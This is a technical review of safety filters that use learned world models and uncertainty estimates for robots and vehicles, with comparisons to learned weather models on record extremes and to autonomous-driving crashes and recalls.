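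In *Multistep Belief Space Dynamics Learning For Risk-Aware Control*, Gibson, Vlahov and colleagues (2026) built a planner for a full-size off-road vehicle. They found a direct penalty on uncertainty hard to tune, because uncertainty is always large at high speed, even in an open field where it does no harm. They write that "uncertainty should only be penalized as it relates to the environment". Their planner therefore predicts a spread of possible positions and penalises possible collisions across that spread, so the vehicle can drive fast in the open and slow down near obstacles. Their model mainly estimates aleatoric uncertainty, so it would still need an ensemble or something similar to detect unfamiliar conditions.

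Designers can check in advance whether a signal relates to danger. Wang recommends comparing it with recorded outcomes and rejecting it if it ranks a dangerous state above a safe one less than 65% of the time. Disagreement reached 60% in the navigation test. In *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang and colleagues suggest comparing uncertainty in harmless but unfamiliar states with uncertainty just before a violation. If the two are about equal, penalizing uncertainty will make the agent avoid new places but not accidents. Both checks need some recorded violations or closely matching simulated ones.

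## Tests of safety filters built on world models, in simulation and on robots

A safety filter can overrule an agent, whereas a penalty only changes which plans the agent prefers. A bad filter allows accidents or interrupts harmless tasks. Since 2025, several groups have measured both kinds of error in filters that rely on learned models, including in tests on real robot arms.

### How a latent safety filter measures danger

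The latent safety filter that Nakamura and colleagues introduced judges an action by the safety value of the latent state that the action would produce. Its failure classifier gives each latent state z a margin ℓ(z), which is negative if the state is a failure and positive otherwise. The safety value V(z) is the lowest margin the robot will meet from z onwards if it follows the fallback policy, which does everything it can to stay safe. The value of a state follows from the value of the next one:

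V(z) = min{ℓ(z), maxₐ V(z′)}

where z′ is the latent state that the world model predicts after action a.

Suppose a robot is pushing a cup towards the edge of a table. If it slows down, the model predicts margins of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3 over the next three steps, so the value is the smallest of these, 0.1. If it keeps pushing, even the best reaction afterwards gives predicted margins of 0.3 and −0.2, so the value is −0.2. A filter with a threshold of 0.05 lets the robot slow down but replaces the push with the fallback.

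In Seo and colleagues' version, each rollout used to learn the value starts from a recorded scene and runs for up to 20 or 30 steps with no new camera image to correct a false prediction.

Suppose the log contains no cup that went over the edge. The model might predict that the cup reappears in the middle of the table, with a margin of 0.5 instead of −0.2. The value of continuing to push then rises to 0.3, so the filter allows the push. The fallback policy also fails, because it picks the action with the highest value and therefore chooses pushing (0.3) over slowing down (0.1).

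Seo and colleagues observed such a jump with a simulated car that had to avoid a grey circle and a purple rectangle. In the training data, the car never drove into the rectangle. When it did so in a rollout, it "teleported" to a safe position outside.

### Treating high disagreement as a failure

Seo and colleagues' filter, UNISafe, treats high ensemble disagreement as a failure by replacing the margin with

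min{ℓ(z), κ(ε − u)}

where u is the disagreement about the step that led to z, ε is the threshold and κ is a positive scaling factor. With κ = 1, ε = 1 and u = 1.4, the margin is at most −0.4, however safe the predicted state looks. The value function carries this low margin back to earlier states, so the filter can steer away before the robot reaches the uncertain region.

This works for the teleporting car if the ensemble members disagree about the step into the rectangle. The members may agree again once the car has jumped to a familiar position, but the value keeps the lowest margin along the way. A filter that checks only how familiar the predicted state is misses the jump. In a test where the training drives never entered the dangerous region, such a filter classified 44% of unsafe states as safe, compared with 5% for UNISafe.

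UNISafe's accuracy depends heavily on its calibrated disagreement threshold. When Seo and colleagues raised the threshold by 0.3, the filter classified 56% of unsafe states as safe. When they lowered it by 0.3, that share fell to 3%, but the filter rejected 15% of safe states instead of 7%. *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (2024) uses calibrated ensembles to guide a planner instead of a filter. The planner uses model predictive control (MPC), which means it makes a new plan at every step.

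Accounting for the model's uncertainty improves a safety filter less when the training data contains enough accidents. Seo and colleagues trained filters on 1,000 careful drives plus some random ones, a few of which hit the obstacle. They averaged each filter's accuracy on safe states and on unsafe states. With 10 random drives, the average was 79% for a filter that ignored uncertainty and 93% for UNISafe, which accounts for it. With 500 random drives, both reached 97%.

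### Failures and unfinished tasks in block plucking

In a harder simulated task, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three so that the top block came to rest on the bottom one. Seo and colleagues trained the world model on 3,000 attempts and tested each filter from 1,000 starting positions. A run counted as unfinished if time ran out before it succeeded or failed.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
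|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Ignores uncertainty | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe without separating out noise | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

The filter in the last row uses a simpler measure of disagreement that mixes epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. It has the fewest failures, but whether it is the best filter depends on how much worse a failure is than an unfinished run. If a failure is c times as bad, the weighted total per 100 runs is 20c + 8 for UNISafe and 18c + 28 for the simpler variant, so the variant is better only if c is above 10. UNISafe is clearly preferable when a failure means a dropped toy block, but when it means an injury, the variant's two-percentage-point lower failure rate could justify the extra unfinished runs, if the difference is real.

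Seo and colleagues then varied the blocks' size, weight and friction. The failure rate was 52% without a filter, 49% with the filter that ignores uncertainty and 22% with UNISafe, which also left 14% of runs unfinished. UNISafe overrode 40% of actions, about as many as before, so it may have reduced failures by intervening often in general rather than by detecting the new physics through disagreement.

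A policy trained with an uncertainty penalty like MOPO's failed in 63% of ordinary runs and 95% of harder ones. Adding the UNISafe filter to the same policy reduced these figures to 26% and 36%, although it left 33% and 23% of runs unfinished. In this task, the filter's firm limit on uncertainty prevented far more failures than a penalty that the policy could trade against reward.

### UNISafe on a real Jenga tower

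Seo and colleagues also tested UNISafe on a real robot arm playing Jenga, a game in which players pull blocks from a tower without toppling it. Their training data consisted of 480 successful attempts, 90 failures and 150 random movements that did not touch the tower. A person steered the arm by remote control while the filter checked each command. The person could tilt and pull blocks freely, but UNISafe intervened when a command put the tower at risk.

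The researchers replayed 50 recorded command sequences that had toppled the tower. With UNISafe active, the tower fell in 8% of the replays, compared with 82% for the filter that ignores uncertainty. That filter did worse despite a stricter value threshold (0.2 instead of 0.05), set to offset its inflated safety values. The difference is too large to be chance. But every sequence had originally failed, so the test could not measure how often UNISafe would disrupt a move that would have succeeded.

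If disagreement is too high even for the fallback action, UNISafe halts the robot until a person intervenes. In demonstrations, the arm kept working when the target block had a new colour but halted when the scene looked very different from the training images. Seo and colleagues write that the filter can detect towers with an entirely different arrangement of blocks as unfamiliar, but cannot reliably protect them.

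They also state that their calibration covers only the detection of unfamiliar steps and does not guarantee that the whole system is safe. The method assumes that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and meets no unknown disturbances. They add that predictions can be wrong even for steps the filter classifies as familiar.

### A slippery zone that disagreement did not detect

Cao and Bansal, in *When World Models Lie*, tested a case that breaks the assumption about disturbances. They trained a world model on 1,500 drives of a simulated car, then added a slippery zone that made the car move 1.5 times as fast. UNISafe's disagreement score barely changed when the car entered the zone, and the score stayed below the alarm threshold until the car hit an obstacle. A map of the score across positions and headings showed no visible difference between inside and outside the zone.

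ACoFi, a filter by Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, also failed to prevent a collision. As Cao and Bansal describe it, ACoFi compares the value predicted for an action with a new estimate made after the next observation, and raises its safety threshold if the new estimate is lower. But both estimates come from a value function trained in the same wrong world model. In the slippery zone, for several steps the new estimate was no lower than the predicted value, so the threshold did not rise in time.

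Cao and Bansal's own filter uses the observed prediction error instead. At each step it measures

eₜ = ‖zₜ − ẑₜ‖

where ẑₜ is the latent state that the world model predicted and zₜ is the one it infers from the new camera image. Adaptive conformal inference turns recent errors into a radius. The filter then searches all latent states within that radius of the next prediction and uses the lowest value it finds.

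Suppose the predicted state has a value of 0.3, the threshold is 0.15, and the value can fall by at most 0.1 for each unit of distance. With a radius of 1, the lowest possible value is 0.2, so the action goes ahead. If errors grow and the radius reaches 2, the lowest possible value is 0.1, so the fallback takes over. The error rose sharply when the car entered the slippery zone, and the filter steered the car away from the obstacle.

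This criticism of disagreement as the only warning signal is valid and is consistent with Khan and Šiljak's results on a slippery floor. It does not refute UNISafe's results in block plucking and Jenga, because Seo and colleagues explicitly excluded unknown disturbances. The car study is also a demonstration in one simulated setting and does not report failure rates over many runs.

### The simulated arm: fewer failures or more finished tasks

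Cao and Bansal next tested their filter on a simulated arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. When the world model had only its natural errors, their filter had the fewest failures and succeeded about as often as the other methods.

They then created a mismatch between the model and its observations, either by changing the length of one model step from 0.1 seconds to 0.05 or 0.2 seconds, or by delaying the camera images by up to four steps. Under these shifts, their filter had the highest success rate. UNISafe had the fewest failures but left many runs unfinished, because its disagreement score repeatedly crossed the threshold and the resulting interventions eventually made the robot stall.

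Cao and Bansal's filter also left more runs unfinished after the shifts. The fallback moved the arm away from the vase, but the original policy had not learned to resume the task from there. Cao and Bansal argue that an unfinished run is less serious than a failure, because the vase is still standing and the robot can try again. The same argument supports using UNISafe when failures are serious enough.

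The comparison may exaggerate the difference between the filters. Both kinds of shift directly increase the gap between predictions and observations, which is what Cao and Bansal's filter measures. A heavier globe or a looser grip would test the filters on a physical change. All the filters also used the same value threshold of 0.15, whereas Seo and colleagues set different thresholds for different filters in their Jenga tests. UNISafe might have stalled less with a threshold chosen for it.

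### Hardware runs with a dustpan and a tomato

Cao and Bansal tested four filters on a real robot arm whose task was to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. They recorded 20 successful and 20 failed throws under each of three conditions and replayed every throw with each filter, for a total of 480 runs. They counted how many failed throws each filter rescued and how many successful throws it left intact.

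- **Familiar throws:** every filter rescued a significant number of the failed throws.
- **Sudden, forceful throws:** Cao and Bansal's filter and UNISafe rescued many, while ACoFi and the filter that ignores uncertainty rescued few.
- **Camera images delayed by ten steps, about two thirds of a second:** Cao and Bansal's filter still rescued many. The next best filter rescued half as many.

UNISafe's good result on forceful throws makes sense because the sudden jerk was an unfamiliar action, and the ensemble members' predictions for it differed. With delayed images, each input still resembled the training data, so the predictions differed little even though they were wrong.

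The delay also increases the observed prediction error even when the world model is accurate. A filter doesn't have to distinguish camera problems from model errors, because caution is sensible in both cases.

These runs are better evidence than the car demonstration, but each condition had only 20 failed throws. If a filter rescued 10 of them, the true rescue rate could plausibly be between 27% and 73%. The replays also sent a fixed series of commands, so they could not reproduce the stalling that UNISafe showed in simulation.

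### Why observed error can come too late

The filter can measure a prediction error only after the robot has taken the step. In the slippery zone, this delay was harmless because the car's speed changed on entry, while the obstacle was still far enough away to avoid. The car in the braking example would get no such warning, because at a steady speed it moves the same way on a slippery road as on a dry one. The observed error would stay at zero until the car braked hard, and by then it could no longer stop in time.

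Cao and Bansal reduce this problem at the start of a run by using the largest allowed radius until the filter has recorded some prediction errors. This does not protect against a change later in the run, after many accurate predictions have made the radius small.

The radius also covers only the next prediction, while the value depends on many later steps. If a car normally moves 5 cm per step but now moves 7.5 cm, it is 2.5 cm further than predicted after one step. If it needs ten steps to turn away, it travels 25 cm further than the value function accounts for. Distances between latent states do not correspond directly to centimetres, so the filter may still react strongly enough, as it did in the tests, but this is not guaranteed.

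Cao and Bansal prove a limit on how often the error exceeds the radius. With the simulated arm's settings, the limit is 47% of the steps in a 100-step run. It holds with 95% probability, and only if the run is exchangeable with the calibration runs. This condition is needed because the radius is capped to keep the filter from considering absurdly distant states. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that their method is reactive and gives no formal guarantee of safety.

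*StressDream* (2026) searches for bad outcomes before the robot acts, using a world model that generates video from random noise. It adjusts the noise for ten optimization steps to make the predicted safety score as low as possible, while a second objective keeps the predicted future plausible. In tests with a simulated car whose motion was partly random, this detected plausible failures that rollouts from unadjusted noise missed. The method is most useful when the training data contain the dangerous outcome but a typical rollout does not show it. It would probably not predict a skid if every training drive was on a dry road.

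### Failure detection on two-armed robots

Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) found in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* that a world model's own uncertainty detected failures slightly better than its observed prediction error did. They trained the model only on recordings of normal runs, in which a technician remotely steered a two-armed robot that handles cables in a data centre. The main failure was a dropped cable. The model predicted a mean and a standard deviation for each part of the next latent state, and the average standard deviation was the uncertainty score.

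Ward and colleagues set the alarm threshold to allow false alarms in 15% of normal runs. Averaged over 32 ways of choosing the calibration data, the uncertainty score detected 95% of failures and observed prediction error detected 87.5%, and both gave false alarms in about 12% of normal runs. The test set contained only nine failures and seven normal runs, so the difference in detection amounts to less than one failed run. The results show that both signals can work on a real robot, but they don't show which is better.

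Ward and colleagues also tested their method on Push-T, the block-pushing task that Khan and Šiljak used. Uncertainty was generally higher when they halved or removed the friction, whereas Khan and Šiljak found that ensemble disagreement fell on a slippery floor. Instead of ensemble disagreement, Ward and colleagues measured the spread that a single model predicts, and they also gave that model a history of images, positions and actions. They scored whole runs that ended in failure, so the uncertainty may have risen because the block ended up in unusual places, not because the model detected the low friction.

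In one recording, the score rose quickly before the robot dropped the cable, early enough that there would be some time to react. It also rose during harmless attempts to grab a cable, because such attempts were rare in the training data. Ward and colleagues' system only raises an alarm, so a person or a fallback controller would still have to prevent an accident.

### Using the model only at run time

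A filter can also avoid learning its safety values from rollouts. Tayal, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *V-OCBF*, learn them directly from recorded transitions. Their value function is a control barrier function B(x), which is positive in states from which the system can stay safe. The filter chooses the action closest to the proposed one that satisfies

dB/dt ≥ −B

When B is 0.2, for example, it may fall by at most 0.2 per second. The permitted rate shrinks as B approaches zero, so in theory B never becomes negative. The filter needs a dynamics model only to calculate how fast B would change under each action at that moment.

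The log doesn't contain the result of the best possible action in every state. Training therefore gives more weight to recorded transitions with good outcomes, without evaluating the model on untried actions. Too much weight can make the barrier rely on outcomes that were good only by luck. For a simulated hopping robot, increasing the weight setting from 0.9 to 0.99 raised the safety cost from 0 to 0.27.

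Tayal and colleagues compared three ways of using a model for a simulated car that had to avoid an obstacle. An imitation policy without a filter stayed safe in 49% of episodes.

| How the filter uses a model | Safe episodes |
|---|---|
| True dynamics at run time | 99.5% |
| Learned model at run time only | 98.3% |
| Learned model in training and at run time | 94.6% |

Replacing the true dynamics with a learned model at run time raised the share of unsafe episodes from 0.5% to 1.7%. Using the learned model to train the barrier as well raised it to 5.4%. Tayal and colleagues also tried a poorer model at run time, with about three times the prediction error, and 3.7% of episodes were unsafe. The poorer model therefore did less harm at run time than the better model did when it was also used to train the barrier. A likely reason is that a run-time error affects one decision, while training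 can spread an error to the values of many states.

The car was simple, with a state of three numbers and dynamics that did not change. Tayal and colleagues also added random noise to the steering, which hardly affected safety. But that noise averaged zero, unlike the errors that a slippery road causes. A slippery road would also make the recorded transitions outdated, so the barrier itself could be wrong even though it was trained without a learned model.

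### Fewer accidents while the robot is learning

The filters described so far protect a policy that has already learned its task, but many accidents happen during learning. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, by Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, presents Dyna-SAuR, which learns a filter and a policy together. The method first fits an ensemble of dynamics models to some initial data. In rollouts of the ensemble, the filter then learns to avoid both failures and regions where the ensemble is uncertain. The policy practises with the filter active in the real environment, which was a simulator in these tests. The new data make the ensemble certain about a larger region, so the next filter can restrict the policy less.

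During filter training, each safe and certain step gives a reward of 1, and leaving that region gives a reward of −100 and ends the rollout. A small extra penalty trains the filter not to forbid more actions than necessary. Without that penalty, the filter for a cart that balances a pole still prevented failures well, but the cart performed its task less well.

Eisele and colleagues tested Dyna-SAuR on this cart and on a two-legged walking robot, with ten training runs for each. It had at least 100 times fewer failures during training than three other methods, one of which had no safety mechanism. None of its training runs on the cart had more than one failure. The method without a safety mechanism achieved higher rewards on both tasks. On the walking robot, Dyna-SAuR's performance soon stopped improving, probably because the certain region expanded too slowly in a 17-dimensional state space.

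They also checked whether the model was accurate where the ensemble was certain. For the first five models in one cart run, they compared predictions with the simulator on two grids of 6,561 states, using 32 actions in each state. Every prediction in the certain region had an error below 0.01. The model was also accurate in a large area outside that region, so the filter was more restrictive than it needed to be. The check supports using ensemble disagreement to detect unfamiliar states and actions, but it provides no evidence about slippery floors because the dynamics never changed.

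### Missed hazards and needless stops

| Method | When it intervenes | Hazards it can miss | Cost of its caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent filter without uncertainty | Predicted safety value is low | Any hazard the world model predicts wrongly | Small: 1% of block-plucking runs unfinished |
| UNISafe | Value is low or disagreement is high | Changed dynamics that leave disagreement low | 8% of block-plucking runs unfinished; frequent stalls in the shifted arm tests |
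| Cao and Bansal's filter | Value is low somewhere within the recent error range | Hazards that strike before the first large error | Some unfinished runs when the policy cannot resume its task |
| Ward and colleagues' monitor | Predicted spread is high (alarm only) | Failures that look like normal operation | False alarms in about 12% of normal runs |
| V-OCBF | Barrier value would fall too fast | Dynamics that differ from the log | Slightly lower reward than with the true dynamics |
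| Dyna-SAuR | Action would lead to failure or uncertainty | Changed dynamics that leave disagreement low | Lower reward and slow exploration |

Disagreement and observed error miss different failures, so a designer could use both. Disagreement can warn of an unfamiliar situation before the robot enters it, and observed error can reveal changed dynamics after a step or two. If each signal has a 5% false-alarm rate, a filter that reacts to either has a false-alarm rate of at most 10%. None of these studies tested that combination, and UNISafe's stalls suggest that more alarms could make a robot much less useful.

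The harm from a needless stop also depends on the machine. A robot arm that halts near a vase leaves it standing, so UNISafe's halt rule is a reasonable last resort for an arm. A car that stops on a motorway or a drone that shuts off its motors could cause the accident the filter was meant to prevent. Such machines need a fallback that remains safe when the learned model is wrong, such as slowing a car early enough that it can stop on a slippery road.

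## Evidence from weather forecasting, driving and robot testing

Weather forecasters use learned dynamics models in conditions that no experimenter chose. They can check each forecast against measurements within days, and the weather regularly breaks records. A learned weather model predicts the state of the global atmosphere a few hours ahead, usually six, from its current state. A rollout extends the forecast to ten days or more. The model has no action input because forecasters don't control the weather. The laws of physics also stay the same, so a record-breaking storm is a case of changed inputs.

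### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Meteorologists rank tropical cyclones, including hurricanes and typhoons, from Category 1 to 5 by wind speed. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested whether a model can predict a storm stronger than any in its training data. They used FourCastNet, an early learned weather model, and ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather from observations and a physics model. They trained five networks on each of five versions of the 1979–2015 data, then tested all 25 on Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

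| Training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| All data | Storms intensify, but not quite enough |
| A random quarter removed, strong storms kept | About the same |
| Category 3–5 storms removed everywhere | Storms stop intensifying near the training limit |
| Strong storms removed in the Western Pacific only | Storms there still intensify, usually less accurately |
| Strong storms removed in the North Atlantic only | Storms there still intensify, usually less accurately |

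A storm's central pressure falls as it strengthens. The researchers counted a storm as Category 5 when its pressure was below 970 hPa. In the data without strong storms, tropical pressure never fell below 988 hPa. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, they ran each of the five networks from 51 slightly different starting states. All 255 forecasts from the networks trained without strong storms predicted that Lee's pressure would stay above 980 hPa for five days. Nearly all the forecasts from the networks trained on the full data predicted that it would fall below 970 hPa, though about a day late.

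Agreement among separately trained networks was therefore not evidence that the forecast was right. When the researchers started the forecasts from a storm already stronger than any in training, the networks predicted that it would weaken. Berger and colleagues found a similar drift towards states like those in training in simulated robots.

The networks trained without strong storms predicted global weather, storm tracks and weaker storms about as well as those trained on the full data, so standard tests did not reveal the problem. Neither group reproduced the normal balance between wind and pressure near the centre of a strong storm, so a missing physical law did not explain why their forecasts of strong storms differed.

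The results were more encouraging when the training data lacked strong storms from only one ocean basin. For 3 of the 13 Western Pacific storms, networks trained without strong storms from that basin did about as well as networks trained on the full data. Training on strong storms from outside the tropics did not help, even though their pressure can be equally low. Those storms get their energy from temperature contrasts, while tropical cyclones get theirs from condensing water vapour. The training data apparently had to include strong storms of the same physical type, but not from the same basin.

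Learned weather models may be able to predict a storm stronger than any in a region's training data if they have seen similar storms elsewhere. In April 2024, a storm brought 60 mm of rain in 12 hours to the area around Dubai, where the highest value in the training data was 33 mm. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that two learned models, GraphCast and AIFS, predicted more than 50 mm five days ahead. A third, FuXi, predicted the storm but put the rainfall below 33 mm. The training data contained many similar storms elsewhere with as much rain or more, and the researchers found no evidence that the models had extrapolated from weaker storms.

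A designer can use this distinction when deciding what data to collect. A delivery robot with data from icy streets in one city may handle ice in another, but data from damp streets only may not be enough.

### The dispute over record heat

Removing storms from the training data shows what a model cannot learn without them, but not how often this matters in practice. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) examines this using weather from 2018 and 2020 that broke the local record for the month. It compares three learned models (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi) with HRES, a physics model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF).

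Across all of 2020, the learned models were usually more accurate than HRES. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES was more accurate at almost every lead time (the interval between making a forecast and the time it describes). The learned models underestimated temperatures during record heat and overestimated them during record cold. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. They also tended to miss the same records, so comparing them with one another would have given little warning.

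Wessel, Spuler and colleagues argued in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (October 2026) that this comparison was unfair. The learned models are trained to minimize squared error, which rewards predicting the average of all possible outcomes, whereas HRES simulates one possible outcome. If the record is 41°C and the temperature is equally likely to reach 38°C or 42°C, the learned model predicts the average, 40°C, and therefore no record, despite a 50% chance of one.

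Wessel and colleagues therefore tested ensembles, which produce many possible outcomes. They compared two learned ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, with ECMWF's physics ensemble on land temperatures in 2022. The table shows how much each ensemble reduced the error in the predicted probability of a heat record three days ahead, and how many records were hotter than all of its forecasts.

| Ensemble | Reduction in probability error | Records hotter than every forecast |
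|---|---|---|
| Physics | (baseline) | 39–45% |
| Physics, statistically corrected | 14% | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% |

The physics ensemble's main fault was that its forecasts varied too little, as did the predictions of some of the robot ensembles. A simple correction fitted to past forecasts removed most of the complete misses.

The result depends partly on what counts as a record. Wessel and colleagues took the true temperatures from ECMWF's operational analysis, which contained 795,818 records for 2022. ERA5 contained 622,799, and only 317,268 appeared in both. When they used ERA5 instead, the learned ensembles lost most of their advantage and did worse on some measures. When compared with readings from 5,778 weather stations, the learned ensembles did better again, reducing probability error by 7–19%.

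Wessel and colleagues make a strong case that learned ensembles can predict record heat at least as well as a physics ensemble. But averaging probably does not explain all of Zhang and colleagues' result. HRES had its largest advantage at short lead times, when the possible outcomes have diverged little and their average should be close to any one of them. Wessel and colleagues tested only heat, in a single year, and they do not rule out problems with extrapolation. A local heat record may also be ordinary weather somewhere else, so their result is compatible with the failure on unseen cyclones.

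### Better cyclone forecasts and combined models

Newer models have improved quickly at forecasting cyclones. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues tested learned ensembles on 178 cyclones in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026). In 2025, FGN, the design behind WeatherNext 2, predicted storm positions better than the physics ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms they could compare, but it still underestimated peak winds. ECMWF's learned model also predicted hurricane tracks very well in 2025 but showed no skill at predicting intensity, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026).

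Part of the intensity problem comes from the training data. ERA5 divides the atmosphere into cells about 28 km wide, which are too coarse to capture a cyclone's strongest winds. In *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026) therefore also trained their model, WeatherNext Cyclones, on measurements from nearly 5,000 observed cyclones. Its five-day forecasts had an average position error of 230 km, compared with 370 km for ECMWF's physics ensemble. Its three-day wind-speed error was 3.75 knots smaller than that of a specialized US hurricane model.

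This is strong evidence that better data can correct an error that looked like a basic weakness of learned models. It does not show that the model could predict a storm stronger than any in its data, because the researchers did not withhold the strongest storms. Unusual tracks may also remain difficult. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone tracks better than physics models overall, but not the rare tracks that turn suddenly.

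Forecasting centres now run both learned and physics models. ECMWF put its learned ensemble into operation alongside its physics ensemble in July 2025 (ECMWF, 2025). The learned models still start from an estimate of the current atmosphere that comes from a system built around a physics model. ECMWF (2026) describes independent learned systems as "not yet operationally proven".

The centres combine the models in several ways:

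- **Pooling forecasts.** The US weather agency NOAA runs an ensemble with 31 learned and 31 physics-based forecasts. NOAA's *NCEP AIGEFS/HGEFS Operational Verification* reports that it consistently outperforms either half alone.
- **Steering the physics model.** Polichtchouk, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid ensemble forecasting combining physics-based and machine-learning predictions through spectral nudging*, pulled a physics ensemble towards learned forecasts, but only for weather patterns wider than about 2,000 km. The physics model still calculated the smaller ones. Forecasts in the tropics stayed useful for up to two days longer, and cyclone tracks improved without making storm intensity less accurate.
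- **Averaging predictions.** US hurricane forecasters use averages of several models' predictions as guidance. Alet and colleagues simulated adding WeatherNext Cyclones to these averages, with a weight that they tuned on cyclones from 2022. Track errors fell by 28% on average and intensity errors by 6%. The combination also predicted intensity better than WeatherNext Cyclones alone at longer lead times, so the physics models still contributed.

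Combining models helps most when they make different errors. If two unbiased forecasts have the same typical error σ and their errors have correlation ρ, the typical error of their average is

σ√((1 + ρ)/2)

Averaging two equally accurate forecasts reduces the error by only 3% if their errors have a correlation of 0.9, and by 13% if the correlation is 0.5. Alet and colleagues found that their learned model's errors were often less correlated with physics models' errors than the physics models' errors were with one another. Adding a second learned model trained on the same data would probably help less than adding a physics model, since Zhang and colleagues' models tended to miss the same records.

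Pooling forecasts is better than averaging them for a safety constraint. If all 31 physics forecasts predict a dangerous storm and none of the learned ones do, the pooled ensemble still gives the storm a 50% probability, while an average would predict a storm of medium strength. A robot designer could check a learned model against a simple physics model in the same way and take the prediction of greater danger seriously.

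### The Tempe crash, second by second

An automated car may have seconds to compare models instead of the hours a weather centre has. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. It was night, but the road was dry and had street lighting. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published the findings of its investigation in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

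The timeline below combines NTSB findings, as reported by Bus & Motorcoach News and Smart Cities Dive, with details from *Blind Spot*, a summary on the DeepLearning.AI website.

| Time before impact | What the driving system did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Detected Herzberg |
| 5.6–1.5 s | Changed its classification of her several times and restarted its tracking each time |
| 1.5 s | Treated her as a stationary object partly in the lane and planned to steer around her |
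| 1.2 s | Recognized a moving bicycle on a collision course and dropped the plan |
| 0.2 s | Alerted the operator that it was slowing down |

Restarting the tracking made it impossible to predict the pedestrian's path. A system needs at least two positions to calculate an object's speed. Someone walking across the road at 1.4 m/s moves far enough in one second for the system to predict that she will enter the lane. But if the system discards her earlier position whenever it changes her label, she appears to be standing still.

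The delay used up most of the available distance. At 40 mph (17.9 m/s), the car was about 100 m away when it detected her and about 21 m away when it recognized the danger. With a friction coefficient of 0.8, full braking from that speed takes 20 m, so the car might barely have stopped in time if the brakes had acted instantly. But Uber had disabled the system's emergency braking and steering because they behaved erratically.

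The wrong path prediction was only one of several causes:

- **Perception:** the system never correctly classified Herzberg as a pedestrian.
- **Rules:** its design did not allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.
- **Response:** it could not brake hard once it recognized the emergency.
- **Supervision:** the operator was watching a video. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber had recently cut its test crews from two people to one and had no formal safety plan.

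Uber told investigators that its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before impact. The car would then have been about 72 m from the point of impact, and slowing at only 2.2 m/s² would have stopped it in time. Uber's claim about the software is plausible, but it comes from the company itself.

The crash shows how dangerous a wrong prediction can be, but it is weak evidence about learned dynamics models. The known causes of the missing path were the tracking resets and the assumption about crosswalks, and training a pedestrian motion model on more data would not have fixed either.

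### Prediction errors in recent robotaxi recalls

Two later recalls involve prediction more directly. In December 2023, two Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck while a tow truck was pulling it backwards at an angle. Waymo said its software had predicted the pickup's motion incorrectly because the two trucks pointed in different directions, and it recalled the software in February 2024. This resembles changed dynamics, because a towed pickup moves differently from one under its own power.

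In April 2025, an empty Zoox robotaxi in Las Vegas predicted that a car approaching from the side would continue into the road. The car stopped instead, and the two collided. Zoox recalled the software on 270 vehicles the following month. A car stopping is a familiar event, so the problem may have been too much confidence in one of several likely outcomes. A planner that had also allowed for the car stopping could have slowed earlier.

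Recalls don't show how rare failures are. Waymo's researchers compared the company's first 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities and found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. This is good evidence that a system that relies on predictions of other road users can be safer overall than human drivers. But the figure covers the whole system, including its sensors, its rules and its choice of where to drive, so it does not show how often the predictions are wrong or how much worse they become in unfamiliar situations. To show that, companies would have to publish how often their cars meet such situations and how often the predictions then fail.

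### Testing robots and cars inside learned simulators

Developers also use world models to look for failures before they happen on a real robot or car. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) adapted Google's video model Veo to generate video predicting the results of a two-armed robot's actions. They edited images of real scenes to add new objects, backgrounds and distractions, then ran the robot's policies in the generated video.

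The researchers compared the simulator's predictions with more than 1,600 real trials, covering eight versions of the robot's policy and five tasks. The simulator correctly predicted which versions would perform better, in both familiar and altered scenes, and which kinds of change would reduce performance most. This is one of the strongest positive results for a world model under changed inputs because it is based on so many real trials.

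Ranking policies is easier than certifying that one is safe. Suppose policy A causes a dangerous contact in 2% of real trials and policy B in 4%, but the simulator reproduces only half of these contacts. The simulated rates are 1% and 2%, so the ranking is correct. But if the safety limit is 1%, policy A passes even though its real rate is twice the limit. Ariq and Ahmad's analysis of shared errors leads to the same distinction between ranking and certification.

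Choromanski and colleagues also used the simulator to search for unsafe behaviour. This is sensible because engineers can check a simulated accident with a careful real test, and a false alarm only wastes time. The absence of simulated accidents is less informative. Suppose ten situations would lead to an injury and the simulator reveals six. Once engineers have fixed those six, the simulator shows no more accidents, but four dangerous situations remain. To estimate how many the simulator misses, engineers need real failures found without it.

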